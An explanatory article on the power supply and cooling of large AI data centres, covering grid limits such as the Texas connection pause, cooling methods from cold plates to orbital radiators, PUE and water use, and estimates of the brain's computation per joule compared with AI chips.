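This counts only the computing hardware. To estimate the peak power of a whole site, Epoch AI multiplies the hardware's power by a default factor of 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about the site. By these defaults, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts and Colossus 2 about 1,320, which would reverse their order. Colossus 2 also leads in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so either site can be called the largest AI data centre, depending on the measure.

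Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, with the rest going to other processors, networking, cooling and power conversion. At that ratio, a 1,400-watt Blackwell Ultra accelerator accounts for about 3,500 watts of the site's power. NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt site allows only 2,500 watts for each Rubin accelerator, although Rubin uses more power than Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA may have left out part of the site's load or assumed that the chips run below their maximum rating.

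Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The brains of 8.2 billion people use about 164 gigawatts, at 20 watts each. At full capacity, the data centres would therefore use nearly a fifth as much power as all human brains combined.

### Is electricity the bottleneck?

Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit the growth of AI supercomputers before chips or money do. If the trend they measured continues, the leading system in 2030 would have two million accelerators, between 1% and 27% of that year's estimated production. Its hardware would cost about $200 billion, which looks feasible given AI companies' spending plans. But it would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site has ever used.

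Epoch AI, however, argued in a December 2025 essay that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. One reason to agree is that electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. Epoch AI (2026) puts the cost of the completed Colossus 2 at $58 billion, for 1,531 megawatts of computing hardware. Even if its owner had to build generators to power it all, at $3 billion per gigawatt, they would add only about 8% to the cost. A company that can pay this can often avoid waiting for the grid. Epoch AI (2025) also found that building a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less.

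But spending more doesn't immediately increase the supply of turbines or transformers. Latitude Media reports a backlog of orders for gas turbines, partly because data centres need constant power. Buyers of large transformers have often waited two years or more. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposed sites plan to run on their own off-grid power, so their developers would wait for equipment makers instead of the grid operator.

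### The Texas pause

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 1,800 requests for connections by August 2026, about 90% of them from data centres. The requests totalled more than 474 gigawatts, while the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met is a little over 90 gigawatts.

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. It also stopped its first joint study of large new users. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

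The permits resumed in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT was due to report the audit results by 10 December.

The pause didn't cover data centres that generate all their own power or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, because neither needed ERCOT's approval (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). The order therefore gave developers another reason to buy gas turbines.

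Developers will build far less than the 474 gigawatts they have requested. A developer can apply in several places and then build in only one, or apply before finding any customers. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the first study. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the load "will not actually come here". But the top tier alone would add more than 70% to the record demand on the Texas grid.

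Local opposition may be harder to overcome than a shortage of equipment. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes Democrats and Republicans fighting projects over grid reliability, pollution from gas generators and use of scarce water. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium. Developers have also been slow to share information. Before the pause, only 28 of 377 data-centre firms answered a state survey on water and power. Almost all answered the compulsory audit, but by early December the developers of only six projects had said they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

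New York had already imposed a one-year halt on similar projects in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Even so, developers have kept planning new data centers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide in the first half of 2026, each for more than 100 megawatts. A pause in one state mostly moves or delays construction, though similar rules in many states could slow the growth of the largest clusters.

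### How much power might one run use in 2030?

The most detailed forecast comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI. It starts from the growth in total computation per training run and then accounts for better hardware and longer runs:

**growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)**

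Each year, the computation used per training run has grown 4- to 5-fold, the efficiency of leading GPUs 1.4-fold, and run length 1.26- to 1.5-fold. Dividing 4.5-fold growth in computation by 1.4 for efficiency and again by 1.4 for run length gives a 2.3-fold increase in power per year, close to the 2.2-fold increase Epoch AI found in actual training runs.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Many already take more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for much longer risks finishing with an outdated model. Epoch AI therefore expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20% per year, so more of the extra computation has to come from larger clusters. If run length grows by 15% per year, the formula gives a 2.8-fold increase in power per year. But the limit on run length could instead slow the growth in computation, and power would then grow less.

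The forecast range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold per year. S&P Global gives the resulting figures for the largest training runs:

| Year | Power of one of the largest training runs | Number of 20-watt brains with the same power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100–150 MW | 5–7.5 million |
| 2028 | 1–2 GW | 50–100 million |
| 2030 | 4–16 GW | 200–800 million |

The forecast for 2028 looks realistic, since several sites of that size are already under construction. Epoch AI expects the largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, to reach about 2.3 gigawatts of computing hardware that year. A company may not use a whole site for one run, though, since AI companies currently divide their power about equally between training, experiments and inference.

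The forecast for 2030 is much less certain, because it extrapolates from past trends without modelling the electricity supply in detail. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks would have a combined capacity of about 9.1 gigawatts when complete, and they belong to competing companies. A single run at the upper end of the range would need nearly twice as much. Companies would have to start building much larger sites soon or connect many smaller ones. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

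## How GPU clusters are cooled

Nearly all the heat from a gigawatt cluster ends up in the outdoor air. If that air warms by 10 °C, the site has to move about 80,000 cubic metres of air every second. Before reaching the outdoor air, the heat crosses several solid layers and at least two streams of liquid, and the temperature drops at each step.

### From the transistor to the outside air

The transistors in a chip sit on one face of the silicon. Their heat passes through the silicon to the opposite face, then usually through a thin layer of paste or soft metal and a copper lid. A cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for liquid, sits on top of the lid. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant for the Rubin generation is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a common antifreeze. It can enter the rack at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C.

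Pumps send the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where thin metal plates separate it from a second stream of water. The plates let heat through while keeping the coolant in the racks clean. The second stream carries the heat to a dry cooler, a large outdoor coil with fans that works like a car radiator.

The table lists temperatures along this path on a 35 °C day. The coolant temperatures come from NVIDIA, the silicon limit is the one assumed in the earlier Rubin example, and the other values are plausible for a well-designed site.

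| Point on the path | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Hottest silicon | 85 °C |
| Coolant leaving the rack | 55 °C |
| Coolant entering the rack | 45 °C |
| Water flowing out to the dry cooler | 51 °C |
| Water returning from the dry cooler | 41 °C |
| Air leaving the dry cooler | 45 °C |
| Outside air | 35 °C |

The largest single temperature drop, 30 °C, occurs across the few millimetres between the silicon and the coolant. At 2,300 watts, the thermal resistance between them can be at most 0.013 °C per watt. The earlier limit of 0.017 °C per watt left out the coolant's warming.

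Rubin's two large dies can have a combined area of at most about 17 square centimetres, so the heat flux is around 135 watts per square centimetre. That is roughly 20 times the heat flux of an electric hob, and more than 5,000 times what would cross the surface of a human brain if all the brain's heat left that way. Silicon conducts heat fairly well, but at this flux the temperature drops by about 9 of the 30 degrees across a standard thickness of 0.775 mm, leaving 21 for the lid, the layers around it and the cold plate.

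### Why warm water can cool a chip

A data centre needs a chiller to cool water below the outdoor air temperature without evaporation. A chiller is a large refrigerator whose compressor uses electricity to move heat from the colder side to the warmer one. Older data centres blew cold air through their servers and often ran chillers in warm weather. NVIDIA says cooling has historically used up to 40% of a data centre's electricity.

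Water at 45 °C is cold enough to cool chips that run at 80 °C. Outdoor air is cooler than 45 °C nearly everywhere for nearly the whole year, so a dry cooler can usually cool the water on its own. The human body runs at about 37 °C, so it has a much smaller margin. On a 38 °C day, it can lose heat only by sweating, while a dry cooler still works without evaporating any water.

Warmer coolant lets a site run without chillers on hotter days. According to manishklach, a personal technology blog, the chillers have to start at about 28 °C outdoors if the coolant is supplied at 35 °C, and at about 40 °C if it is supplied at 45 °C. The second figure leaves only 5 °C to drive heat through two heat exchangers, which is tight. The size of the gain is still plausible, because each degree added to the coolant temperature lets the site tolerate one more degree outdoors.

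According to Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that water at 45 °C makes chillers unnecessary. But Ali Heydari, who directs data-centre cooling at the company, expects data centres in some climates to need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. A chiller used this rarely consumes little energy over a year, but the owner still has to buy it and reserve enough power to run it on the hottest afternoon.

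### Air and water in a 130-kilowatt rack

The fluid formula from the first section shows why air cooling fails in a modern AI rack. Suppose a rack gives off 130 kilowatts. If water carries away all of it and warms by 10 °C, the rack needs

**130,000 W ÷ (4,190 J/kg/°C × 10 °C) ≈ 3.1 kg of water per second**

Air can warm by a little more, say 15 °C, but the rack needs far more of it:

**130,000 W ÷ (1,200 J/m³/°C × 15 °C) ≈ 7.2 m³ of air per second**

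The front of a rack 60 centimetres wide and 2.5 metres tall has an area of 1.5 square metres. Air would have to cross it at almost 5 metres per second even if the cabinet were empty, and much faster through the gaps between components. The power needed to move a fluid is the pressure drop times the volume flow, divided by the efficiency of the fan or pump. With a pressure drop of 500 pascals and 50% efficiency, the fans would use about 7 kilowatts. Pumping the water would take only about 0.6 kilowatts, even against two hundred times the pressure, because the volume is so much smaller.

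| Coolant | Warming | Flow needed for 130 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 15 °C | 7,200 litres per second |
| Water | 10 °C | 3.1 litres per second |
| Insulating oil | 10 °C | about 7.4 litres per second |
| Boiling fluorinated liquid | none | about 0.9 litres per second |

The last two rows use typical properties of such fluids, which vary between products. If the rack warmed its water by only 0.33 °C, as much as the brain warms its blood, it would need about 94 litres of water per second.

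### Fans and cold plates

In an air-cooled server, fans blow air across metal fins attached to the chip. If the fins are large enough, this can cool a chip that gives off a lot of heat. NVIDIA's H100 gives off up to 700 watts from a main die of 8.14 square centimetres, or about 86 watts per square centimetre, and many data centres cool it with air. But the fins take up space, which limits the power of a whole rack more than that of one chip. A rack of H100 servers uses only about 41 kilowatts.

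Air cooling is still the norm outside AI. It needs no pipes near the electronics, and a technician can pull out a server without draining anything. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common rack density was 4 to 5 kilowatts, and that 76% of operators had no rack of 30 kilowatts or more. In a GB300 rack, the 10% of the heat that liquid doesn't capture is 13 kilowatts, more than the total heat from a typical rack in that survey.

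Cold plates remove the need for tall fins, so the accelerators can sit closer together. NVIDIA reports that two of a rack's standard height units now hold equipment that used to fill six. The Rubin rack, whose accelerators can give off 166 kilowatts, has no fans because liquid also cools its networking parts.

The main weakness of cold plates is that they don't touch the silicon. *AI chips are getting hotter*, Bolgar's article for Microsoft on the company's cooling research, compares the layers in between to blankets. Sashi Majety, a programme manager at Microsoft, expects that in as little as five years, anyone still relying heavily on cold plates will be "stuck". Microsoft has its own alternative to promote, but the arithmetic supports the general worry. Doubling Rubin's heat flux would double the temperature drop between the silicon and the coolant from 30 °C to 60 °C. To keep the silicon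 at 85 °C, the coolant would then have to leave the rack at 25 °C instead of 55 °C.

AI companies buy cold plates because they can't otherwise run 72 of these accelerators as one tightly connected rack. Liquid cooling also saves some money, but too little to explain why companies use it. NVIDIA estimates that a 50-megawatt site can save over $4 million a year in energy and water, or about $80,000 per megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 will cost about $38 million per megawatt of computing hardware.

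### Immersion and boiling

Immersion cooling puts the electronics in direct contact with a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, usually an oil. In the simplest version, whole servers hang in an open tank. Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* describes another version, in which a pump circulates the fluid inside a sealed server case and directs it at the hottest parts. A small heat exchanger in the case then passes the heat to water. Iceotope, which sells the equipment, says this water can also arrive at 45 °C. The claim is plausible for servers with moderate power, because the fluid touches every component and no part depends on cool air.

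However, oil is a worse coolant than water. It absorbs less than half as much heat per litre, conducts heat about a fifth as well and is harder to pump through narrow gaps. Cooling a chip as hot as Rubin with oil therefore requires a cold plate or a strong jet. Technicians also have to lift dripping servers out of heavy tanks. Immersion is better suited to sites where operators want quiet, sealed machines than to the largest training clusters.

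In two-phase cooling, the liquid boils on the hot surface. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without raising the liquid's temperature, so every chip gets coolant at the same temperature and the flow can be small. The vapour moves to a condenser, turns back into liquid and returns. Sweat also cools skin by evaporating, but the body loses the water.

If a boiling liquid forms too many bubbles on a chip, they merge into a film of vapour that insulates the surface, and the chip's temperature jumps. For the usual electrically insulating liquids in a still pool, this happens at roughly 15 to 20 watts per square centimetre on a plain surface. To avoid this, a Rubin chip would need a lid that spreads its heat over an area seven to nine times larger, or a pump that forces the liquid through channels to sweep the bubbles away.

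Many of the liquids are fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly in nature. 3M, a leading supplier, announced in 2022 that it would stop making all such chemicals by the end of 2025. Operators have to contain the vapour carefully because it poses an environmental risk and the fluid is expensive.

### Channels etched into the silicon

Cutting coolant channels into the chip itself is the most direct way to shorten the heat's path. In a 2025 test, Microsoft engineers etched grooves about as wide as a human hair into the back of the silicon and ran coolant through them. With the Swiss company Corintis, they used AI to design a branching pattern, like the veins in a leaf, that sends more liquid to the chip's hot spots. The engineers then cooled a server running the core services of a simulated Teams video meeting.

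Microsoft's *Microfluidics cooling* (2025) reports that in lab-scale tests, the channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and reduced the maximum temperature rise of the silicon in a GPU by 65%. These are nearly the same result, since cutting thermal resistance to a third also cuts the temperature rise by two thirds. In the Rubin example, a 65% reduction would shrink the 30 °C drop to about 10 °C. The chip could then run 20 °C cooler, be cooled with water 20 °C warmer, or give off almost three times as much heat. Bolgar notes that the gain depends on the chip and the workload, so it may well be smaller for Rubin.

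In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University removed 790 watts per square centimetre from a silicon chip by sending water through channels in the silicon. The chip warmed to 71 °C above the incoming water. At Rubin's heat flux, a chip cooled this way would be about 12 °C warmer than the incoming water, close to the estimate from Microsoft's result.

Such channels are still not standard after 45 years, which suggests that manufacturing is the harder problem. They have to be deep enough not to clog but shallow enough not to weaken the silicon, and Microsoft's team went through four designs in a year. The package must also never leak. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* adds the difficulty of mass production, the lack of common standards and doubts about reliability. If a chip's channels clog, an accelerator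 worth tens of thousands of dollars is lost, whereas a clogged cold plate can be replaced separately.

### Power usage effectiveness

The standard measure of how much electricity a site spends on everything except computing is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

**PUE = power of the whole site ÷ power of the computing hardware**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reaches the computers. At 1.5, the site uses another half a watt on cooling, pumps and power conversion for every watt of computing. The same ratio for a resting adult who uses 80 watts and has a 16-watt brain is 5, although the rest of the body does much more than support the brain.

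In Uptime Institute's surveys, the average PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators stopped mixing hot and cold air and let their rooms run warmer. It has fallen slowly since then, to 1.52 in 2026. This average is a poor guide to AI clusters, because a small server room from 2005 counts as much as a hundred-megawatt site. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.36 when sites are weighted by capacity. New sites routinely reach 1.3 or lower.

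A lower PUE matters most when grid power is scarce. With a one-gigawatt connection, a site can run about 735 megawatts of computing hardware at a PUE of 1.36 and about 833 megawatts, or 13% more, at a PUE of 1.2.

PUE can also mislead, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing. A site whose servers use 100 megawatts, including 8 for fans, and whose other equipment uses 30 megawatts has a PUE of 1.30. If the owner removes the fans and nothing else changes, the site uses 122 megawatts instead of 130, yet its PUE rises to 1.33. Comparisons between air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites should therefore start from total power per unit of work.

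### Water or electricity

Many data centres cool their water by letting some of it evaporate in a cooling tower. Evaporation can bring water below the temperature of the surrounding air, so these sites need chillers less often, but they use up water. Evaporating a litre absorbs 2.4 million joules, the same as for sweat, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat entirely by evaporation uses 1.5 litres.

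NVIDIA estimates that conventional sites with cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, or 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is plausible because it is about three quarters of the water needed to remove all the heat by evaporation. At this rate, a gigawatt site would use about 27 million litres a day, about as much as 90,000 Americans use at home. NVIDIA says water use can fall to nearly zero in favourable climates with dry coolers and 45 °C coolant.

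Water usage effectiveness measures how many litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, explains why published values are hard to compare. Some companies report consumption, the water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return, while others report withdrawal, which includes water they later send back. Almost none report drinking water and treated sewage separately, and seven of the twenty largest operators don't publish a value. Among those that do, Amazon and Meta had the lowest values. Amazon paid for the study, though the researchers say they kept full control of it.

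Replacing cooling towers with dry coolers and chillers usually saves water overall, even though it takes more electricity and most power plants evaporate water too. Suppose the switch raises a site's PUE from 1.15 to 1.30, so that each kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.15 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Even if the power plant evaporates 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is on the high side, that adds 0.3 litres, while the site saves 1.1 litres. But the site also needs 13% more electricity, which is a serious drawback for a developer who has waited years for a grid connection.

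### Heat trapped in stacked chips

Engineers would like to stack processors on top of each other, which shortens the wires between them and fits more computing into each litre. A cold plate only touches the top of the stack, though. Heat from the bottom layer has to pass through all the layers above, and each of them adds its own. If every layer produces the heat flux q and every layer has the resistance r per unit of area, the bottom of a stack of n layers is hotter than the coolant by

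**ΔT = q × r × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

If one layer alone would warm by 5 °C, the bottom of a four-layer stack would warm by 50 °C and the bottom of a ten-layer stack by 275 °C. The rise grows roughly with the square of the thickness, as it does in a solid ball of brain tissue without blood flow. Designers can avoid this by designing the lower layers to use little power. Memory chips use much less power than processors, which is why stacks of memory are already common, unlike stacks of fast processors.

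A better solution is to send coolant through the stack. Bolgar describes a design in which small round pillars hold the chips apart and liquid flows between them. Each layer would then have its own coolant, much as every part of the brain has its own capillaries. The gaps would take up some of the space that stacking saves, and the electrical connections between layers would have to run through the pillars.

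### Hot days

Donnellan and colleagues expect average PUE to improve more slowly as developers build more data centres in deserts and subtropical regions. Summer afternoons in Phoenix, Arizona, can reach 48 °C. Air that hot can't cool water to 45 °C, so a site there has to use chillers, evaporate water or slow its chips down for a few hours.

Chillers need the most power in hot weather, when home air conditioning is already straining the grid. If chillers move five joules of heat for each joule of electricity, a one-gigawatt cluster needs another 200 megawatts to run them at full load. Evaporative cooling works very well in dry desert air, but water is scarcest in deserts. Cooling towers are less effective in humid places because water evaporates less readily there. Heat therefore rarely rules out a site, but it raises the site's cost and gives neighbours a reason to object.

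### Radiators in orbit

Several companies want to put AI hardware on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and no one has to wait for a grid connection. But there is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away. A satellite can lose it only by radiation, at a rate given by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

**P = ε × σ × A × T⁴**

A is the area of the radiating surface, and T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal one. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of surface radiates 413 watts. A flat panel that radiates from both faces sheds 827 watts per square metre, so one megawatt needs

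**1,000,000 W ÷ 827 W/m² ≈ 1,200 m²**

This assumes that the panel absorbs nothing. A real one takes in heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, allows 150 watts per square metre for this, assumes that the radiator has a partly blocked view of space, and adds 25% to the computing power for the satellite's other equipment. With a radiator at 350 kelvins, he gets 2,500 square metres of radiating surface per megawatt of computing. Putting other temperatures into the same formula gives:

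| Radiator temperature | Radiating surface per megawatt of computing |
|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 6,200 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 2,500 m² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,300 m² |

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiators. If the silicon is 30 °C warmer than its coolant, a radiator at 77 °C means silicon at 107 °C or more. An orbital cluster therefore benefits even more than one on the ground from heat-tolerant chips and better heat transfer between silicon and coolant.

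In November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million computing satellites. The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* reports that the first design, AI1, has 160 square metres of radiators for an average computing load of 175 kilowatts. In June, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* had reported up to 110 square metres, and SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives an average load of 120 kilowatts. Both sets of figures come to about 1,090 watts per square metre of radiator.

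If the panels radiate from both sides and absorb nothing, they can shed the satellite's heat at about 49 °C, which suits today's chips. If they also absorb some heat and have a partly blocked view of space, as Turyshev assumes, they would have to run at about 83 °C, and the silicon would be well above 100 °C. Whether AI1 can cool ordinary Rubin chips at full power therefore depends on how well SpaceX keeps sunlight off the radiators. The satellite can run at its peak load of 250 kilowatts only for short periods, because its solar array supplies at most 210 kilowatts.

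Commentators agree more on the physics of orbital cooling than on whether it is practical. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, starts from the same radiation law and concludes that cooling is "definitely doable". Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, considers it possibly the industry's biggest obstacle. The astrophysicist Adam Becker compares the vacuum to a thermos flask and calls the million-satellite plan "a fantasy". But a thermos also has shiny walls that radiate very little, while engineers coat radiators to radiate heat well. Angeris is right that the laws of physics allow it, though the sceptics are right that nobody has built anything close. The International Space Station sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square metres of radiator, or 166 watts per square metre. AI1 would have to shed more than six times as much per square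 metre, although part of the difference is that the station keeps its crew and equipment much cooler than a chip.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes avoiding separate radiators by spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels and letting that surface radiate 370 watts per square metre at 20 to 30 °C. A megawatt of computing with Turyshev's 25% overhead would need about 3,400 square metres, and Turyshev's satellite already has 5,640 square metres of solar panels. The chips could stay cool without long coolant loops, but they would be spread over thousands of square metres, which makes it harder to link them as closely as in a rack.

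The expected number of radiator punctures from tiny meteoroids and debris also grows in proportion to area and time, so Turyshev expects large satellites to need many separate cooling sections with valves between them. A leak leaves little time to react. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a 25 kg computing module that still draws 5 kilowatts after losing its coolant would warm by 25 °C in about a minute.

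The radiators' weight may be the tightest limit. The same paper gives them a mass of 12.5 kg per kilowatt. At the Falcon 9 launch price that Turyshev uses, about $3,400 per kilogram, launching them would cost around $42,000 per kilowatt. He estimates that all the comparable infrastructure of a data centre on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. AI1's smaller radiators would still cost about $16,000 per kilowatt to launch if they weigh as much per square metre. SpaceX is relying on its much larger Starship rocket to lower the launch price. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs*, NVIDIA has redesigned its Rubin rack for orbit at a third of the size of its rack on Earth. A smaller rack still needs just as large a radiator if it gives off the same heat at the same temperature.

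## Computation and learning per joule in brains and AI hardware

Fuel and cooling limit how many watts a brain or a cluster can use. Computation per joule is harder to compare. A chip's data sheet lists its FLOP/s, but neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for the brain depends on what one counts as computation.

### Estimating the brain's FLOP/s

Many recent figures for the brain's computation go back to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross that river, although a better design might need fewer.

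His preferred method counts the signals that pass between neurons:

1. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire on average 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.
2. A simple model of what one arriving spike does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, in case the real effect is more complicated.
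3. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Modelling whole neurons leads to the same range, which works out to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. The upper figure would be enough for a fairly detailed simulation of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

Other assumptions give much higher numbers. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by assuming that each neuron performs 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP, 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. That is the fastest a neuron could fire, and if every neuron fired that fast, the brain would need far more energy than its blood supplies. At an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the same formula gives only 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A simulation may have to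 update each neuron even when it is silent, but then the higher estimate measures the computation needed to run the simulation more than the work of the brain.

Another approach is to take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scale up the computation required. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that the retina detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But artificial networks that predict the retina's actual output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, and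 the networks probably do more arithmetic than the task requires. Because the two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, this method doesn't narrow the range for the whole brain much.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and a person can recognise about ten pictures per second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. If this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex (0.01 to 0.1% of the brain), and a network would need 100 times as much computation to reach human-level performance, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his values for these last two assumptions "very made-up".

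Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his 10¹⁵ figure as its benchmark. In the full version of his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, but real chips are limited in both.

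### Why two recent papers disagree

Olin-Ammentorp and Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, both assume a 20-watt brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, yet their ranges for its energy efficiency don't even overlap. Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse:

**0.7 spikes/s × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) ÷ 20 W = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule**

Sharma instead takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second from earlier literature. Dividing by 20 watts gives 50 to 5,000 trillion operations per joule. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of this range and the previous one differ by a factor of about 45.

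Sharma says the low end of his range counts only spikes that cross synapses. But Olin-Ammentorp counts the same spikes and gets at most 7 × 10¹⁴ per second. Reaching 10¹⁵ would require the highest plausible number of synapses and an average of one spike per second from every neuron. Sharma gets the higher values in his range by adding the processing inside a neuron's branches and then the slower chemical signals between cells.

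Olin-Ammentorp's range is the better estimate of synaptic events per joule, though it may be too high. Using Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex would lower it to between 0.8 and 8 trillion per joule. Synaptic events may also not be the right thing to count. Olin-Ammentorp himself calls it reductive to equate a synaptic event with a multiplication, and Chiel and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency until neuroscientists agree on a biological unit of computation, which they call the BioFlop.

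### Operations per joule, peak and sustained

A chip's rated FLOP per joule depends heavily on the number format. *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics* (2025) gives one version of NVIDIA's H100 as 0.15 trillion FLOP per joule in a 64-bit format and 8.35 trillion in FP8. The FP8 figure assumes sparsity, and the dense value is about half that, or 28 times the 64-bit value. Scientific simulations need 64 bits, but neural networks mostly don't. Synapses don't seem to store precise numbers either. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, which makes 4-bit arithmetic the closest match.

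Peak ratings also apply only when every arithmetic unit is busy. Dividing the computation in a real training run by the electricity it used gives a sustained figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and networking. If the chips ran at 40% of their dense 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the run performed about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 0.3 trillion FLOP per joule. Sharma assumes 1 trillion for the hardware of 2026, which is plausible for newer chips and number formats with fewer bits.

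| System | What the figure counts | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Olin-Ammentorp | Spikes arriving at synapses | 3.5–35 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's range | FLOP/s that would be enough | 0.5–5,000 |
| Brain, Sharma | Assumed operations | 50–5,000 |
| Rubin accelerator at 2,300 W | Peak, dense, BF16 | 1.7 |
| Rubin accelerator at 2,300 W | Peak, dense, FP8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin accelerator at 2,300 W | Peak, dense, NVFP4 | 15 |
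| Grok 4 training run, whole site | Sustained, dense, assumed 16-bit | about 0.3 |
| El Capitan supercomputer | Sustained, 64-bit | 0.06 |

A Rubin chip running at its peak 4-bit rate already falls within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain's computation per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey he uses fall below that range, but he expects the gap to close over the next decade if current trends continue.

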